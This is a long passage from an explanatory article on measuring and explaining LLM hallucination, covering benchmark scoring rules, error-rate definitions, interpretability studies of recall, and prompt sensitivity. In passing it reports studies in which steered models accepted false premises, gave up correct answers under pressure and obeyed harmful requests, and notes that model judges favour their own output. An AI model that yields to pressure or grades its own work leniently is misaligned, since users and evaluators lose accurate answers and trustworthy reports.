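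But they didn't decline nearly enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at L = 9 means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right, even though the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 90%. Telling a model to "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" therefore doesn't ensure that nine in ten of its answers will be correct. Companies have since replaced these models, but the same test would work on their successors.

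Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The model has to work out what is at stake, and a test that states its penalty removes that part of the task. A test could instead hide the penalty and set it to suit each question, but then somebody has to decide how bad each error is. An invented abbreviation does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. The December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, only ranked the outcomes, placing a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

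Open rubrics are thus more useful to people who design tests than to people who ask questions. They could still help a company that builds a medical assistant, for example, because the company can include a threshold in the instructions sent with every question. It would then need to check how much the model's real error rate differs from the threshold. The three-way marking also has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1987", which is often the most useful reply.

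### Which questions go in the denominator

SimpleQA is the simplest of the main tests. A grading model, GPT-4.1 in the experiment above, compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Even these three counts can produce several error rates, any of which could appear in an announcement as the "hallucination rate". Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 43. It is wrong on 2% of all questions, on 3.5% of the questions it answered (2 of 57), and on 4.4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly (2 of 45).

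The 4.4% figure follows the method of AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version as 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, defines

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

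and also reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score is the L = 1 rule again, so it favours guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure.

This hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It can be misleading by itself. A model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong and 5 declined has a rate of 50%, while one with 10 right, 9 wrong and 81 declined has a rate of 10%, yet almost everyone would prefer the first model. Very small models can do well on this measure because they decline to answer so often. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, and LFM3-1.7B, a similarly tiny model, is third in the current one with 8%.

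Comparisons are also unreliable when the test conditions differ. OpenAI's September 2025 post gives SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, apparently the same model as GPT-5-mini: 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% declined. In the later *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions. When the model did answer, it was wrong about equally often, 54% of the time in OpenAI's post and 57% in the paper. The main difference was how often it declined, which can depend on settings that readers never see.

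Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also measures calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This is not a hallucination rate, though it is easy to mistake for one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right.

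### Long answers and source documents

A legal brief or literature review contains many claims, so its error rate can refer to claims, citations or whole documents. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, counted citations. Researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models, then searched for the roughly 8,000 resulting citations in two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. GPT-5.1 had invented 6.57% of its citations.

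That error rate is per citation, which makes the drafts look more reliable than they are. The drafts average about ten citations each. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are real is 0.9343¹⁰, or about 51%, so roughly half of such drafts would contain at least one invented case. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that share, but a judge's clerk still has to check every citation because nobody knows in advance which drafts are clean. Princeton CITP also found that newer models put more citations into each document, so the work of checking can grow even when the error rate doesn't.

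Other long-form tests measure faithfulness to documents supplied with the task. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, models do 120 private legal tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version also compares the work with the source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

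This rule is much harsher than L = 1, because a single serious error cancels everything right in the document. It is closer to how a law firm would treat a memo with a made-up clause. Because only "material" errors count, the judges can ignore slips that don't matter. This answers Reiter's complaint that simple rates count harmless and dangerous errors equally, but it also makes the result depend on what the judges consider material.

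### Error rates in late 2026

The most accurate model on AA-Omniscience is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At its highest reasoning setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference between the two numbers means that it gets about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9% or so. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly that it gets wrong, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

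Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. They therefore answered at most about 4% of all questions wrong, which is at most a third of Claude's figure. But versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64. With so few errors and a net score of at most 64, neither Gemini model can have answered much more than 65% of the questions correctly.

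Which model is better depends on how heavily errors count. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% right, a hypothetical figure within that limit, and so about 1.6% wrong. Claude would lead 67 to 58 at L = 1, but Gemini would lead 55 to 43 at L = 3. Someone collecting ideas to check later might reasonably choose Claude, while someone who will act on the answers unchecked might choose Gemini.

Both kinds of model are far better than those of a year ago. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro led a later Artificial Analysis ranking with 33. After its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of answers right, so its net score of 43 implies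 that about 24% were wrong, twice its successor's share of wrong answers.

Easier questions don't explain the improvement. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked answers don't seem to explain it either. Models that had memorised the public questions would have scored noticeably higher on them than on the private ones, but across 86 models the average difference in score was 0.2 points.

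OpenAI's own figures are harder to interpret. On 3 September 2026 it announced GPT-6 Astra with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from archived copies of the page, that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within a few hours and were back to the original values by the next day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points. That much noise would matter little on a benchmark where models score 60% or 80%, but it is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

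Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical documentation has hardly any details about this test and doesn't give the number of questions. With 500 questions, chance alone would create a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points on either side of 4.2%. With 5,000, the margin would be about 0.6 points. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns cases that users had flagged. If the 4.2% comes from such cases, it isn't an estimate of how often everyday answers contain errors, because people flag conversations that have already gone wrong. The comparison between Astra and Sol would still be informative, since both models faced the same cases.

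OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 极客公园, developers who tried it found it unstable and complained of more hallucinations, despite its excellent benchmark results. Launch-day impressions are weak evidence about an error rate, but they are a reason to test the new model separately rather than assume the 4.2% still applies.

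AA-Omniscience measures what models can recall from their weights, but most people now use assistants that can look things up. In their 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues mention that some models get almost 100% on SimpleQA. Those models could presumably search the web, because gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 22% at the time. So a model's error rate without search is a poor guide to its error rate with search. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, though, because some answers can't be found, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public.

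### How quickly the figures expire

Most published error rates are for old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a review of 1,845 publications that compare language models, found that the models had been available for a median of 474 days when the results came out. The median was 246 days for publications from 2023 and 531 days for those from 2026, when 69% of the publications dealt with models at least a year old. A model of that age would have scored near zero on AA-Omniscience.

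How much this matters depends on whether the old findings still hold. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and compared the trend's value on 30 September 2026 with the original effect. They call a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remains. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

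In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare. The 2023 finding is now classed as expired, but that label is fairly loose. It can apply when a fifth of the original effect remains, which here would be 11%, and the effect can still be strong in individual models. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), which discusses Queen and Zou's study, describes the leading models' rate of invented citations as at or near zero, well below that threshold.

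Turner also gives an example of researchers missing such changes. A paper on OpenScholar, a system that summarises scientific literature, claimed fewer invented citations than a frontier model, but the comparison used GPT-4o, which was long obsolete by the time Turner wrote.

The Princeton results seem to contradict this, since GPT-5.1 invented more legal citations than some earlier models, and the difference was statistically significant. The studies may differ because GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, nearly a year before the newest models that Queen and Zou tested, and because a court decision that few people have written about is harder to recall than a well-known journal article. At the least, progress has been uneven, and users of free or older models can't assume that the best models' results apply to theirs.

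Two related failures have lessened but still occur. One is invented package names, where a model writing code tells the programmer to install a software library that doesn't exist. The other is hallucination in niche domains. The contrast with citations fits the theory of pretraining errors quite well, since facts in niche domains are more likely than scholarly references to appear only once in the training data. Queen and Zou didn't test this explanation, and newer models may have improved on citations partly by declining to answer more often.

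Language models that act as judges favor their own output, which affects measured error rates. This is one of the three findings that grew stronger, and the preference is now larger than when researchers first reported it. It probably matters little on SimpleQA, where the judge only compares a name or a date with a reference answer. It is a bigger risk for long answers, where the judge has more discretion. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics. A company that uses its own model to grade its own model's essays may therefore report too few errors.

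## What happens inside a model when it recalls or invents a fact

Benchmark scores come from a model's answers alone. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity while it answers, alter that activity and see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses small open models or older commercial ones, so it is better evidence of how recall can work than of how often today's best assistants fail.

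### Recalling one fact

Almost all current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, whose units (neurons) process each token separately.

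*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of recall in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Early attention heads merge the parts of a name into its last token, so the list at "Jordan" comes to represent the player and not the country. Later heads extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt, here his sport, and copy it to the final token, "of". The model turns the list at "of" into a score for every possible next token, and "basketball" gets the highest. To locate these steps, the researchers ran a model on a familiar name and an unfamiliar one, copied one internal state at a time from the first run into the second, and measured how much each copy restored the correct prediction.

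Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found similar steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model with one built from *features*, patterns of activity that people can often label. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas step therefore affects the answer, although a more direct route to "Austin" works alongside it. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

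The last step produces a token whether or not the earlier steps retrieved anything. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, so that it behaved like a base model. Haiku had no stored facts about the name, and it continued with "Pickleball". The context required a sport, and with no attribute to copy, the model could produce any plausible one.

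### A signal of familiarity

Haiku answered that it had no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin when asked the same thing as a chat question. So something inside the model must differ between familiar and unfamiliar names.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for that difference with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. They asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Some features were active almost exclusively for known entities, and others almost exclusively for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. One was active for "Yellow Submarine", another for the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael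 Joordan". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

The researchers then altered these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. The unaltered model declined to answer some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were in the same direction but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

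To get these effects, the researchers added a signal about twice as strong as all the model's normal activity at that point. A signal that strong shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but doesn't show that it usually does. In a better test, they changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, and refusals fell sharply. The feature also affects recall. Heads that extract attributes normally pay more attention to a known name than to an unknown one, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names.

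In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that refusal is the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Unfamiliar names activate these features further, and features for known people and topics suppress them. "Michael Jordan" suppresses them enough for the model to answer "Basketball", but "Michael Batkin" doesn't.

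Altering this pathway changed the answers mostly as expected. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features, it sometimes answered the Jordan question with words like "Underspecified". They describe individual responses but give no refusal rates, so the size of the effect can't be compared with Gemma's. Activating the "unknown name" features, however, was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be strong, which the researchers take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

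### A familiar name with a missing fact

The default refusal fails when a name is familiar but the model can't recall the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined to answer.

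Several of the "known" features that respond to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The invented answer therefore depended on a signal about the name, although the question was about which title was linked to that name. Once the model was going to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess.

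This may help explain why models invent references, which the theory of rare facts accounts for poorly. An author's name can appear in thousands of documents, few of which connect it to a particular title. But the evidence comes from one prompt in one model. A proper test would take many authors, measure how strongly each name activates the "known" features, and check whether the model invents references most often when that activation is strong and it has learned few of the author's titles.

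Ferrando and colleagues' definition has the same gap, because they counted an entity as known if the model got two of its attributes right, even if it got others wrong. Asking the model directly is not much help either. When they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### When a stored answer competes with supplied text

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" The feed-forward layers store associations between Poland and Warsaw, which raise the score of "Warsaw" as the next token. Attention heads can copy "London" from the prompt, which raises the score of "London". The answer depends on which effect is stronger. If the model answers "Warsaw", the answer is true but unfaithful to the prompt.

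Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran this test with capitals and five other kinds of fact on 31 open models. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often. Some small models followed the prompt because they had no stored answer to compete with it. On questions about who wrote a book, several of them got nothing right even without a conflicting prompt. The researchers also measured, layer by layer, which of the two capitals each model's internal state favoured. The preference became clear only in the second half of the layers.

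The model doesn't seem to have a fixed mechanism for choosing between memory and context. Earlier work identified "memory heads" and "context heads", but Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which heads changed roles when the conflict changed slightly. The wording around the question also has a large effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital when the prompt used a plain question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country.

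*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five commercial and open chat models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model first answered without help. It then saw a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director, either alone or after its earlier answer in the same conversation. In a separate run of 100 questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document they were given might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

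| Model | False sentence alone | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

The difference between obscure and famous subjects fits the idea of competition, because facts about famous subjects appear more often in training and should leave stronger associations, but Gemini showed almost no difference. DeepSeek's low figures are harder to interpret because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer. A model that kept its own answer was not necessarily right, since accuracy without any document ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5.

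Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. This helps someone summarising a discharge letter but not someone checking a rumour, so a developer has to decide which behaviour the application needs. The documents were single invented sentences, though, and Jeripity Venkata warns that results from such tests may not carry over to real documents.

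### How one wrong token shapes the rest

A model normally can't delete what it has written, so a wrong token changes which words are likely to come next. After writing "Pickleball", Haiku correctly described the game as a mix of tennis, badminton and table tennis. Only the link to Michael Batkin was false, and the accurate description makes that link look researched. Once GPT-5 had started expanding PGGB with "Polynomial", the most likely next words were mathematical terms beginning with G, G and B.

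Averaging token probabilities can hide a guess. Suppose the first token of a false answer had a probability of 0.3 and each of the next four had a probability of 0.95. The average is 0.82, which looks fairly confident, even though the model was guessing at the first token, the only one that determined the factual claim.

A model can commit to giving an answer even before it states the fact. Haiku's refusals typically begin with "I apologize", but its false answer about Karpathy began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", after which hardly anything fits except a title. A model can still correct itself later, as models that write out their reasoning sometimes do, but only if a correction becomes more probable than continuing the answer.

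Direct measurements of this effect are harder to find than explanations of it. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message reported the model's earlier answer, and 84.0% when that answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. Claude's rate fell from 94.2% to 85.1%, but Llama's rose slightly. The second version also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the model's own words may not be the only cause of the drop.

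Lists of references provide weaker evidence that early errors cause later ones. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 108,000 references from memory. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list, then fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to models listing the papers they remember best first, which would produce the same decline even if early errors had no effect on later entries. Starting some lists with a false reference and others with a real one would show whether early errors contribute to the decline.

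### Neurons that predict hallucination

If a model's internal activity differs when it makes an error, it might be possible to detect errors or even prevent them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that behave differently when an answer is false. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. The second group therefore contains stable errors, which asking again doesn't reveal. For each neuron, they calculated its share of its layer's output while the model was writing the answer, then trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using as few neurons as possible.

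The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons to predict errors. On balanced sets of new trivia answers, where guessing scores 50%, it was right 83.6% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 65.2% when it used the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and, for most of the six models, on questions about things that don't exist, though it did worse than chance on the latter for Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so the signal existed before post-training.

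How far this transfers depends on what counts as a new domain. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On Gemma, a detector trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions scored only 0.626 on trivia.

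Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much poorer transfer in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. However, their six domains included moral judgments, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code. Wrong answers in these domains are often not invented facts, so there is no reason to expect a detector of failed recall to work on them. Chen and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against a single signature. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, detectors for false titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of papers) each worked well on their own field but performed close to chance on the others.

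Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 "hallucination neurons" they selected in Gemma closely tracked neurons outside the selection. Repeating the search on resampled data gave partly different sets, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three groups of questions. The classifier seems to pick a few representatives of a widespread pattern, so which neurons it selects depends partly on chance.

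These neurons can predict errors without causing them. Gao and colleagues strengthened and weakened the neurons' activity and found that stronger activity generally made models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading text, gave up correct answers under pressure and obeyed harmful requests. This doesn't show that silencing the neurons makes ordinary factual answers more accurate.

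Attempts to test that have been disappointing. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the neurons in three models, and hallucination rates changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. When Cavus and colleagues silenced them, accuracy fell slightly, by 2.4 points on trivia in Gemma and 0.9 on biomedical questions in the medical version. They count this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but a cure for hallucination should raise accuracy.

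In the most encouraging result, Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8% by silencing the neurons linked to false titles, and the share of correct authors from 17.5% to 23.7% by silencing those linked to false authors. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references, and the same treatment made venues less accurate. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut accuracy in every other field to about 10% or less, which looks more like general damage to recall than an effect specific to titles.

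## Why small changes to a question change the answer

Two wordings of the same question, such as "Who wrote it?" and "Who was the author?", produce different internal states in a model and slightly different scores for every possible answer. The same answer usually still scores highest, but the top answer changes when two were nearly tied.

### Near ties

Before the software chooses a token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a *logit*, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are in contention, 1987 and 1989, and 1987 leads by a gap of g. Its probability is then

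p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If the model's score for 1987 is 0.1 higher than its score for 1989, the probabilities are 52.5% for 1987 and 47.5% for 1989. A paraphrase that shifts the gap by 0.2 in favour of 1989 swaps these percentages, and greedy choice now gives 1989. If the gap is 3 instead, the same shift only lowers the probability of 1987 from 95.3% to 94.3%, so the answer stays the same. The paraphrase changes the scores equally in both cases, but a user would call the model unreliable on the first question and reliable on the second.

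Gaps should be narrower for facts that the training text rarely mentions, which fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that most models gave up their own answers more readily on obscure subjects. But a wide gap doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, and a changed answer is sometimes right where the original was wrong.

### From a paraphrase to a shift in the scores

How far a paraphrase shifts the scores depends partly on the *displacement*, the difference between the internal states that the two wordings produce. It also depends on the *gradient*, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number of the internal state. For small displacements,

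change in output ≈ gradient · displacement

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Real internal states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the lead of 1989 over 1987 has a gradient of (0.5, −0.2), and a paraphrase moves the state by (0.6, 0.5). The lead then changes by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is enough to reverse the near tie above. A paraphrase that moved the state by (0.2, 0.5) would leave the lead unchanged, because its two effects cancel.

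Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use this approximation to explain why language models are so sensitive to wording. They apply it to the log probability of the right answer, and a standard inequality then limits the size of the change:

|change| ≤ length of gradient × length of displacement

In the example, the two lengths are about 0.54 and 0.78, so the limit is 0.42, roughly twice the actual change of 0.2.

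If a model brought all wordings of a question to nearly the same internal state, the displacement would shrink towards zero and so would the limit. Image classifiers do something similar: when Liu and Chu trained one to sort photographs into ten categories, pictures from the same category moved closer together through most of the network. They also put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 templates and ran them through 11 small language models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. In these models, wordings of the same question moved apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the displacement grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

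The contrast with image classifiers is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu rescaled the image features to a length of one before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. A displacement of 70 means that they didn't rescale the language models' states. These states tend to get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between the states for two wordings can grow even if they point in nearly the same direction. A high limit also doesn't mean that a large change will occur, and the approximation is reliable only for small displacements.

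Liu and Chu also ran a model on two wordings of a question, copied the internal state from one run into the other partway through, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer differed between wordings by 2.49 on average without copying, so one wording typically made that answer about 12 times as probable as the other. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, copying it halfway cut it to 1.06, and copying it three-quarters of the way cut it to 0.73, or a factor of about two. The other models followed the same pattern. Part of this decrease is built into the test, because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the runs can diverge, but the results do confirm that wording affects the answer through these states.

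Within each family, models with a lower limit also had a lower PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of instability. This score is the share of pairs of wordings in which one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. If 9 of 12 wordings get right answers, 27 of the 66 possible pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so the score is 0.41. But each family had only two or three models, which is weak evidence for a correlation.

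A bigger problem is that a change in log probability need not change the answer. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a model may well continue with a line break or an introductory phrase instead of a letter. This lowers the probability of every answer letter. If the logits of A and B both fall by 2, the gap between them stays the same. The account therefore explains how wording affects the scores better than it predicts which answers will change.

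In most of the models, typing errors moved the internal state further than stray spaces, capitals and punctuation did, and synonyms moved it least. This hints at which changes are most likely to cause trouble. Liu and Chu attribute the difference to tokens, the word pieces a model receives as input. If a nurse types "apixabn" instead of "apixaban", only one letter is missing, but the model receives a different set of tokens.

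### How much wording matters

The best-known measurements are from 2023 and 2024 and cover models that are all now obsolete. Sadrieh (2026) summarises them in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam. Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 points in accuracy between formats that differed only in details such as capitals, spacing and separators. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and showed that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model ranked higher. Bigger models were not necessarily steadier. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

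In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered questions from well-known benchmarks in four ways: damaging words with typing errors, splits, merges and extra spaces; padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines; adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and having GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

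| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing is the most ordinary of these changes, and it lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 was the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so its result may not hold for the settings most people use. They also warn that the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, may be easier to answer than human ones because they standardise the language.

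Every model scored lower when words were damaged, but the damage was far heavier than a hurried user would cause. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typing error. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by about 2%. Asking Claude to reason step by step helped only slightly, reducing its average loss under the three most harmful kinds of word damage from 2.79 points to 2.38.

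An average loss can hide instability, because some questions go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore divided the variation in each model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Variance between questions reflects difficulty, since some questions are hard in any wording, while variance across wordings of the same question reflects *brittleness*. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten wordings, a second in none, and a third in five. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.083 comes from differences between wordings of the third question, so brittleness accounts for a third of the total.

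In most of the open models, brittleness made up about half of the variance. In the commercial models it made up more than a quarter, but a few unstable questions can produce that share because a strong model's total variance is small. If a model always gets 97 of 100 questions right, always gets one wrong, and gets two right in half of their wordings, brittleness accounts for 25.5% of the variance. The estimates are also upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation.

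Even small effects matter when comparing models. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. A lead of one or two points on a leaderboard may therefore reflect the format of the questions.

Sadrieh's results suggest that a single wording is rarely best for every question. Sadrieh compared how much wording changes the score on an individual question with how much it changes the average score over a whole dataset. If a question's best and worst wordings differ by 40 points on average, but the best and worst wordings overall differ by only 18, then 55% of the variation depends on the match between wording and question. This share averaged 54% across 11 datasets and four models. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, where a few wordings did badly on nearly everything. Near ties would produce the high overall average, since each question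 has its own gap and the same paraphrase can push different questions in different directions.

### Is the sensitivity real?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that evaluation methods create part of the measured sensitivity. A scoring program that expects the letter B may mark "The second option is correct" wrong. A paraphrase may also change the meaning of the question, and then a different answer is not an error.

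Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset and concluded that models usually handle synonyms but often fail when the sentence structure changes. One example described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and breathing difficulties. The model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in the format the prompt required. When the prompt's vocabulary changed, the model gave the same diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is" instead of "answer". When the sentence structure changed, it diagnosed pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs.

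A wrong label could break a hospital's software, but a doctor reading the reply would hardly notice it. The changed diagnosis is the instability that matters for trust. A score that counts both as failures exaggerates the danger to the reader. Some of Alkaeed's synonym replacements also change the meaning. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" is harmless, but the method also replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it). The models tested, which include GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, are also far too old for the results to show how current assistants handle medical questions.

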